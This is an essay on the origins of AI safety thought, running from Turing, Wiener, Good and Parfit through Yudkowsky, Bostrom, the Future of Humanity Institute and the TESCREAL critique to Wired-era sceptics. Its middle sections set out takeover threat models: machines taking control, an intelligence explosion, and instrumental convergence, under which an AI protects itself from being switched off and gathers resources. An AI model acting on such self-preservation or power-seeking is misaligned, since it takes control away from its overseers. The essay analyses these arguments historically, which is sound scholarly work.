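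Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It operated from the Atlanta area. Although it may have been the first AI safety organisation, it began as an attempt to build the dangerous technology itself. Its stated mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and its website that autumn gave 2008 or 2010 as the most likely dates for success.

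"Friendly" was nevertheless a real change. Eighteen months before the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in June 2001, Yudkowsky had wanted almost any superintelligence that could arrive in time. In the paper, he asked whether a transhuman mind would benefit the world and proposed a design for one that would. He had circulated a draft to academics and futurists for comment (Yudkowsky, 2001), and when he announced the institute's tax-exempt status, he wrote that the institute was beginning to "evangelize" the idea. Still, he regarded Friendliness mainly as insurance, and the institute meant to start programming as soon as it could afford to.

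### What changed his mind

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky attributes the decisive change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thinking. He already knew of two processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. This third example made him look for what all three had in common. He called them "optimization processes", meaning anything that steers the future into a small part of what is possible.

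A machine of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a way of scoring the outcomes. A better model makes it better at reaching high scores but does not change what gets a high score, so becoming more intelligent would not make the machine good. Someone could give it any scoring rule, including one that would have it steer just as competently towards a world with no people in it.

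Yudkowsky then re-examined his 1997 design. As far as he could make sense of it, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use, and wiped out humanity for nothing. Bostrom had made the essential point to him in 1998, that knowing what is good is different from wanting it.

The date matters because the institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005. Yudkowsky recalls changing his mind after a paper he drafted in 2002, though he is unsure of the year, and a reader who seems to have known him then placed the change about a year earlier. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) already says that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for a friendly AI, so he had changed his mind before the move.

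Another reader, Roko, objected that not every mind steers towards outcomes according to a fixed score, and that nobody had to build one that did. This objection has become more relevant since developers began training AI systems on huge numbers of examples, without writing a score for the state of the world into them. The new argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but finding out whether a particular trained system has bad ones takes experiments.

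Yudkowsky kept some of his earlier beliefs. In 2008 he still thought regulators had usually been too cautious, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. One reader pointed out that this ignores the quack medicines that nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved. But the argument about optimization processes doesn't depend on whether he was right about regulators.

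### Money and recruits from Silicon Valley

In the Bay Area, the institute found much of what the 1999 plan had called for. In the winter of 2005–2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 in donations and then joined its board of advisers. The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, took place at Stanford in May 2006. That November, Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote long series of posts on reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky used these posts to start LessWrong in 2009. Timelines quotes the institute describing LessWrong as a key place to recruit, since many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

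Effective altruists took longer to persuade. GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator and one of the movement's early organisations, thought AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but did not consider the institute a strong option for donors. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set out GiveWell's criticisms at length. The institute's director replied that the criticisms were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons it had not yet explained clearly in writing.

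Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and drew on a Facebook co-founder's fortune, had given the institute more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. An account that traces effective altruism directly back to the Extropians leaves out years of disagreement. Silicon Valley's wealth helped the institute grow, but that doesn't mean it supplied the institute's ideas.

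### The TESCREAL genealogy and its critics

The strongest reading of this history comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements they criticise. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a coming superintelligence), cosmism (much the same as Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). They treat these as one tradition with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that it drives the race to build AGI. Torres has called it "a new, secular religion" whose heaven people must build for themselves.

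Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) also puts Yudkowsky near the centre. Farrell's *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) reports that the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health, immortality and a "glorious transhumanist future", which humanity will reach if it gets AI right. Farrell compares such hopes to those of the Renaissance alchemists, who won royal money by promising endless youth and wealth.

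The comparison with alchemy fits the hopes. It gives less support to blaming California for them, because they had already attracted a Holy Roman Emperor in Prague and so cannot have started there. Yudkowsky used the alchemists to make a different point in 2008. They poisoned themselves because they were working with things they didn't understand, and he thought people building AI could harm themselves in the same way.

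Gebru and Torres are right that the Extropian list and the first AI safety organisations shared people. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all wrote on the list, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom later founded institutes. Much of the vocabulary also carried over, including "Singularity", "transhuman" and "uploading". This overlap doesn't establish what the people who used these words believed about danger.

They disagreed about that from the start. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky answers More, who was sure that AI would reach the human level but doubted that it would then leap to superintelligence. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about how fast an AI could improve itself, and the institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that advanced AI without proven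 safeguards would very probably end humanity, and complained that nobody there had set out a clear argument for it. These three had an Extropian background but did not share the belief in catastrophe, so the background was not enough to produce it.

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is the fullest reply to Torres, but it accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Marc Andreessen wants it to go faster, yet Brennan thinks both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about almost everything. But Brennan objects to treating anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without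 being transhumanists.

Brennan's list is a good place to apply the test of inheritance. Safety arguments need the claims that machines could match or exceed human minds and that AI will be powerful. In 1999, those claims rested largely on extrapolation and speculation, so a sceptic could reasonably have attributed Yudkowsky's belief in them to the influence of the people around him. Now anyone can check much of their content against what AI systems do. The claim about colonising the stars has no such support, but safety arguments don't need it, because a person can want humanity to survive without wanting it to expand into space.

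The second half of Brennan's essay is weaker as a reply. Brennan attacks Torres's hostility to economic growth, but the genealogy could be true even if that hostility is misguided. Brennan also notes, however, that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. This is much the same as what Yudkowsky wants, although Torres rejects the whole bundle.

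## Oxford and the other non-Californian roots of AI safety

In 1998, Yudkowsky warned that any values people write into a machine will contain mistakes. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had published a version of this warning in 1960, and Alan Turing had talked about machines taking control in 1951. Defenders of AI safety can therefore give an account of its origins that runs through Manchester, Massachusetts and Oxford and reaches California late.

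### Turing, Wiener and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) considered machines that learn from experience. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought it probable that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He took the idea from *Erewhon* (1872), a novel by Samuel Butler, who had started writing about the evolution of machines while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand.

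Turing's argument goes from the machines' ability to their taking control without explaining what goals they would have or why people couldn't stop them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" and thought that even then the human species would feel "greatly humbled".

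In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how people could lose control of a machine. He started from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. When a program revises its own strategy, its designers no longer have a working understanding of what it is doing, and it acts faster than they can follow. They may be able to stop it but not realize in time that they should. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't sense their body's position.

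Speed matters more because machines don't always do what their owners want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points in a war that the nation didn't survive. Wiener wrote that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain they have given it the purpose "which we really desire".

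Wiener's argument doesn't require superintelligence, because a machine can act faster than its owner without being cleverer. The argument doesn't require rebellion either. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces the idea of existential risk from AI to Wiener's essay and takes him to mean that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. One passage supports this reading by comparing machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. But the bottle factory in Wiener's example obeys its instructions throughout, and it is much closer to what alignment researchers worry about.

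I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, was working in Oxford when he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the resulting sudden leap an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

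In *Our Final Invention*, excerpted in Gizmodo, James Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually omit this condition. They also omit his opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The condition is circular, since people would need to control the machine before they could trust its advice on controlling it. The explosion also depends on each improvement not being much harder than the one before, which Good assumed but did not prove.

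Good's opening sentence is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 1999, when he wanted superintelligence quickly because he thought humanity would otherwise die. So the wish to build it quickly for the sake of human survival did not begin in California. Like Yudkowsky, Good later changed his mind. Barrat reports that in 1998 Good suspected "survival" in that sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

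Good's idea reached the people who founded AI safety. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist in San Diego, quoted him in the 1993 essay that popularised the word "Singularity", and the Singularity Institute later described its work as making the consequences of the intelligence explosion good. Wiener may have had less influence. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong post, expresses surprise at how much the paper overlaps with the site's own themes. One reader's surprise is thin evidence, but it suggests that the rationalists had reached some of Wiener's points independently.

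### Parfit and Singer on distant people

Moral philosophers at Oxford supplied much of the reasoning for putting extinction ahead of poverty or disease, a priority that a fear of powerful machines doesn't explain.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that leaves 1 percent alive. Parfit thought the death of the last 1 percent made a very much greater difference, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion more. His argument assumes that the survivors of the smaller war could eventually rebuild.

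Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the enormous loss of possible happiness. The other group cares little about the sum of happiness but values science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas may lie far in the future. Neither group has to believe that technology will transform human life. Parfit's own best hope for progress was non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

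An obvious objection is that nobody suffers from never having been born. Parfit responded to part of this in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. He described a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands. It is hard to see why the technician should be excused because the victims were not yet alive. Many policies also affect which people are born, so those people can't complain that a different policy would have been better for them. Under what Parfit called the No-Difference View, killing them or ruining their lives is just as bad as it would be if the policy had not affected who was born.

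But these cases involve people who will exist, whereas after extinction there won't be any. Parfit never found "Theory X", the general theory he hoped would explain how much the number of people matters, so his view of extinction is open to dispute. This dispute matters less for AI safety than one might expect, because a catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would be terrible on almost any moral view. Advocates of AI safety need Parfit's view mainly when they compete with other causes for money and attention.

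Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher then teaching at Oxford, had made a similar argument about distance in space. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he argued that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Someone who would muddy their clothes to save a child drowning in a pond should also help a starving child in Bengal. If distance in time matters as little as distance in space, future people have a similar claim to help. But in a 2021 column, "The Hinge of History", Singer warned that thinking about current problems in terms of extinction can shrink them to almost nothing.

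### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the field its central term. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The concern with annihilation is close to Parfit's, but the idea of lost potential owes much more to transhumanism.

Bostrom sorted these disasters into four classes, and only "bangs", or sudden extinctions, can be described without mentioning posthumanity. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that achieves very little of what was possible, and a "whimper" is one that gradually loses the things people value. By this definition, a peaceful and happy civilisation that remained human for ever would be an existential disaster, though many people who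 fear extinction would call it a success. *Existential risk*, a reference page on a LessWrong mirror site, also quotes an explanation from Bostrom's institute that "humanity" here does not mean the species *Homo sapiens*.

Bostrom's 2013 restatement, *Existential Risk*, replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible control over nature. Under this version, people no longer have to change their biology, but a permanent failure to develop technology still counts as a catastrophe.

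AI safety does not need this part of the definition, because anyone can want to prevent a disaster caused by AI without wanting to become posthuman. Bostrom's 2002 list of bangs, which he ranked roughly by probability, put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, below the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. In his example, which resembles Wiener's bottle factory, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

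### The Future of Humanity Institute and effective altruism

Bostrom was at Yale, not Oxford, when the paper appeared. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, had given the university more than £70 million, then its largest gift ever, and a small part paid for the institute. According to a story in *The misfit prodigy*, Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism.

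In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes how close the Oxford and Extropian traditions were. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, one of his first researchers, had both belonged to the Extropians, and both lodged in Parfit's house.

The Future of Humanity Institute's early work was largely about the ethics of human enhancement, and the European Union funded some of it. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that AI became a main subject after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI got "out of hand". The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and in 2017 it started a governance team that later became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

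The Future of Humanity Institute was never a typical part of Oxford philosophy. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. In 2023, an email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropian list in 1996 became public. In it, he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised and called the email disgusting, and a university investigation concluded that he did not hold racist views. Torres and other critics treated the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. The email and the apology are a fair reason to examine Bostrom's beliefs, but Parfit's argument about extinction was published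 twelve years before the email and doesn't depend on it.

Effective altruism also took shape in Oxford, through the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In an early paper, Ord showed that some health programmes in poor countries do far more good per pound than others, so a donor who doesn't compare them could easily lose 99 percent of the possible benefit. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to effective charities. These ideas extended Peter Singer's and were about poverty.

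The same habit of comparison later led many members to existential risk. According to a Financial Times profile, Bostrom thinks preventing future catastrophes would help far more people than solving cancer or extreme poverty, particularly if civilisation spreads to other stars. Here the transhumanist expectation does affect the conclusion, because settling more stars would mean more future people, which makes a present problem like malaria seem smaller by comparison.

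### Which parts of *Superintelligence* are philosophy

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas into one argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines will probably match human intelligence at some point and then exceed it.
2. The change could be so fast that one project gains power over the whole world.
3. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal.
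4. With almost any goal, it would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
5. Unless its builders solve the problem of control beforehand, it may well destroy humanity.

The claim about goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is analytic philosophy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone doesn't determine what anyone wants. Bostrom avoids relying on Hume by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which a machine could have without any moral motives. The thesis is also compatible with Parfit's view that some claims about reasons are simply true, such as that someone who wants to survive has a reason to get out of the way of a falling rock. If there are moral truths of this kind, a superintelligence might discover them, but it would still have to care about them, as Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in 1998.

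Anyone can also check the reasoning behind the claim about self-protection and resources, known as instrumental convergence. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer if someone switches it off. Bostrom built on work by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in California, but that origin doesn't weaken the reasoning. Roko's objection to Yudkowsky also applies, because the reasoning assumes a planner with a fixed goal.

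The forecasts are different. Bostrom restated Good's explosion as an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does most of the improving itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. The equation clarifies what people disagree about when they argue over an intelligence explosion, but logic can't determine which case is real.

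Transhumanism supplied much of the early confidence that very capable machines were coming. It also gave Bostrom's *Superintelligence* one of its routes to superintelligence, copying a human brain into a computer, for which Sandberg and Bostrom had published a roadmap in 2008. The book's argument works without brain copying, but it still requires the expectation of very capable machines. In 2014 that expectation rested on extrapolation and on surveys of experts, who, Sandberg notes, agreed about little.

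### Cambridge, Estonia, Switzerland and London

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. Rees's concern about catastrophe did not depend on Extropian ideas. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100 without a serious setback. Tallinn, however, became worried about AI by reading Yudkowsky, so his concern had a largely Californian source.

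Shane Legg, a New Zealander, came to the subject through mathematics. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which he wrote in Lugano in Switzerland, includes a formal measure of intelligence that he developed with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent π by the sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula never asks whether the rewards are for anything good. An agent could get a very high score and have appalling goals, which is the orthogonality thesis in mathematical form.

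Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The company also had some early ties to America's AI enthusiasts. Legg had worked for Goertzel in New York, and Thiel and Tallinn were early investors. Google bought the company in 2014.

### The British and Chinese governments

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test companies' models and answer to ministers, an arrangement that conflicts with cyberlibertarian ideas. But the institute draws on the same pool of people as organizations in Oxford and California. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked at both the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI.

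China's government has its own reasons to want AI under control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". These rules have nothing to do with the Californian ideology, and much of what they require would count as censorship elsewhere. But a 2024 framework from a Chinese standards committee also lists AI escaping human control as a risk. That year, Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University, joined Western researchers in Beijing to declare that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, had also been an affiliate of the Oxford governance team.

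### One network of people and money

One objection to the whole rival story is that Oxford and the Bay Area were never really separate, and these connections support it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the Bay Area, where researchers share funders, workplaces, friends and partners. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine had little to gain from pointing this out.

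The Future of Humanity Institute's accounts show that the Californian money arrived in 2017. According to Sandberg, the institute received a little over £4 million from 2005 to 2016, with 60 percent coming from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. Open Philanthropy then made grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although much of the larger grant went unspent because the faculty restricted hiring. *Superintelligence* had come out three years before the first of these grants, so they can't have shaped its argument, but they may help explain why the argument spread so much further than other philosophers' ideas.

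People in Oxford and California were in contact long before money moved between them. Overcoming Bias, LessWrong's forerunner, began as a group blog connected with the Oxford institute, and Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. Ideas and staff also moved from Oxford to California. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Jan Leike, who had worked at the institute, later led alignment work at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic.

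Agreement between a safety researcher in Oxford and one in Berkeley is weak evidence for their shared view, because they have probably read the same books and may have the same funder. Wiener and Parfit provide much stronger evidence because they reached their conclusions before the network linking Oxford and Berkeley existed.

### What a different birthplace shows

Some of the older sources share the technological determinism that critics object to. In *Cybernetics* (1948), in a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces, Wiener wrote that scientists "do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments". Wiener was in Massachusetts and took his worries about automation to the trade unions. His example rules out California as the source of the belief, but it doesn't make the belief true. Critics could reasonably reply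 that technical experts everywhere are tempted to think their work unstoppable, but that reply gives up Barbrook and Cameron's explanation, which relied on hippies, contract work and the politics of one region.

Where the assumptions differ, the older sources give AI safety more support. Wiener's argument about machines that outpace their owners and Parfit's argument about extinction together make a case for caution that doesn't assume markets produce the best outcomes or engineers should be in charge. Wiener expressly rejected the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead with new powers is always better. The case also requires the premise that machines could become capable enough to kill everyone, which a sceptic can dispute on the evidence. It can't justify a private company's decision to build such a machine first.

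## Wired-era optimists who dismissed the risk of superintelligence

Wiener and Parfit argued for caution without drawing on Californian ideas. Defenders of AI safety can also point out that several people closely identified with the Californian ideology have dismissed the danger of superintelligence. If the ideology's spokesmen reject AI safety, it seems odd to call AI safety a branch of it. Barbrook and Cameron took much of their evidence from Wired, so it is the obvious place to look for such spokesmen, though it also ran a long warning about human extinction in April 2000.

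### Bill Joy's case for giving up some research

Bill Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems, a Silicon Valley computer maker, and was its chief scientist. Markoff (2000) reported that Joy was "breaking ranks" with an industry whose members were usually optimistic and self-satisfied.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which included a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about people growing so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning.

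Joy found similar reasoning in a book by the leading roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought people had some protection from this only because governments tax and regulate. Gingrich and the Tofflers, by contrast, had promised that an electronic marketplace would make everyone an entrepreneur.

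Joy's own argument was about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. A bomb explodes once, but an organism or machine that copies itself can spread. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that a small group might be able to make a plague with knowledge alone. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so competition would push them forward. After 20 years of trying to make computers reliable, without much success, Joy also concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things.

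He considered two ways out and rejected both. Colonising space would abandon most of humanity, and the problems might follow the colonists. Defensive shields could be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. A nanotechnological immune system for the planet, for example, might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. That left "relinquishment", or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

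Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that enforcement would be harder for products with large commercial markets. It would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and engineers willing to expose their employers. This is the weakest part of his case, because a government that gives up a weapon it has little use for loses much less than a company that gives up its main product.

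Joy thought the breakthrough to machines that assemble things atom by atom would probably come within 20 years, but it has not happened. He also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, which looks far more reasonable now than it did to most of his readers at the time.

In the spring of 2000, Joy, the chief scientist of a Silicon Valley company, wanted to stop some research, while Yudkowsky was about to help found an institute to build a superintelligence. The Extropians sided against Joy. That May, their website published *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which accused him of ignoring earlier work and called relinquishing the research unrealistic. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, also rejected relinquishment but shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies.

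### Brown and Duguid on social institutions

John Seely Brown ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid was a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused Joy of "tunnel vision". They thought he saw the technology clearly but overlooked the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would redirect it.

Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home, and pessimists predicted apocalypse. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted it and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. They thought Malthus had helped to prevent famine by warning of it, and they thanked Joy for doing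 the same.

Joy had used nuclear history too, but he wrote about the bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared Hitler would build it first, and they carried on after Germany surrendered. Social institutions restrained nuclear power stations far better than the arms race, probably because governments wanted the weapons and feared falling behind. Advanced AI resembles both, since companies sell it to the public and governments want it for defence, so neither precedent is enough to predict how well institutions will restrain it.

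The nuclear power example also has a limit that matters to safety researchers. People turned against reactors partly because of accidents that left nearly everyone alive to object, and an accident with a superintelligence might not. If warnings prompt institutions to act, Brown and Duguid's argument is a reason to give warnings early. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of the argument, Brown and Duguid called it vital to recognise the problems, but objected that prophets of technology make its path seem unavoidable.

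Their technical argument has aged much worse. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language or common sense. They said artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor until it could, among other things, enter a debate or take a class. Language models can now do both, at least in writing.

### Jaron Lanier and the planet of helpdesks

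Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published a broader attack that autumn. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six beliefs that he found among his colleagues:

- Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
- People are nothing more than such patterns.
- Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
- Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
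- Faster hardware will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
- Computers will soon take command of life and matter, perhaps around 2020, and being human will become impossible or unrecognisable.

Lanier counted Wired's Kevin Kelly among the writers entranced by evolution. He thought the last belief followed from the others, and hoped to undermine it by challenging the claim about hardware. Processors double in speed every year and a half or so, but software does not improve to match. His old laptop could index its files in an hour, but ten years later a far faster one needed all night, because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. A small mistake can also break an entire large program. He expected that when robots were ready to take over, a Windows crash would save humanity, and that most people would by then be working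 on "a planet of helpdesks".

Joy and Lanier drew opposite conclusions from the unreliability of software. Lanier's argument is reassuring only if faulty software stops, while Joy's fear makes more sense if it keeps running and does the wrong thing, as the machine did in Wiener's bottle factory. Today's AI models are much closer to Joy's case. When they misunderstand a request, they seldom crash and usually produce a fluent but wrong response.

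Lanier also assumed that somebody would have to write intelligent software, and saw no sign that anyone could. Developers avoided the problem by training large networks on examples, and those networks now write a great deal of software. His point about bottlenecks has held up better. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

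Lanier's remaining objections do not depend on the state of programming. He wrote that treating technology as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because particular people would be responsible for whatever happened. Some of the people he attacked agreed with parts of the essay. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil accepted Lanier's objection about subjective experience. On the Extropian list, Anders Sandberg agreed that there was a lot of "badly thought out fluff" about the coming transformation and admitted he had written some of it.

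### Kevin Kelly's five assumptions

Kelly wrote the most systematic of these dismissals in 2017, for the online magazine Backchannel, according to Long Now, a foundation he co-founded. In the copy on his own site, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argued that the fear of a takeover rests on five assumptions without evidence:

1. AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
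2. People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
3. People can make human intelligence in silicon.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly objected that calling an AI "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, replied in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that playing centre field in baseball also takes many skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them, and therefore better at the job.

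A reader objected that people can list the skills of a centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. That makes it hard to prove that a machine exceeds people in every respect, but a machine could be dangerous without doing so. For example, squirrels remember acorns better than people do, but that does not stop people from cutting down their trees.

Kelly also found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially. Kurzweil had told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort, which suggested to Kelly that only the inputs were growing exponentially. The evidence has partly changed since then. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That is exponential growth in what a dollar buys, but it does not measure how intelligent the best system is. The safety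 argument does not depend on exponential growth, since steady progress could also take machines past people.

Much of Kelly's case against general-purpose AI is now out of date. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't beat specialised ones. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, had correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. That month, AFP reported that an engineer had used the same model to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Kelly was right that no mind can be best at every task, and a specialised chess program may still beat a general model at chess, but a general model can still matter if it is good enough at enough tasks.

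Kelly argued that silicon computers would not think like humans at a useful speed, and that only something close to living tissue could. He may be right, but Felten pointed out that a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not resemble them. Kelly considered AI's strangeness its main benefit, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has a reason to worry about it, because an AI that thinks differently from people may also have different goals.

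Kelly objected to the idea of unlimited intelligence because nothing else in physics seems to be infinite, and he asked why humans might not already be at the maximum. His point about infinity still stands, but a finite maximum could be far above human intelligence. His suggestion that humans might already be there now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. In a December 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than in 1992–2025 combined.

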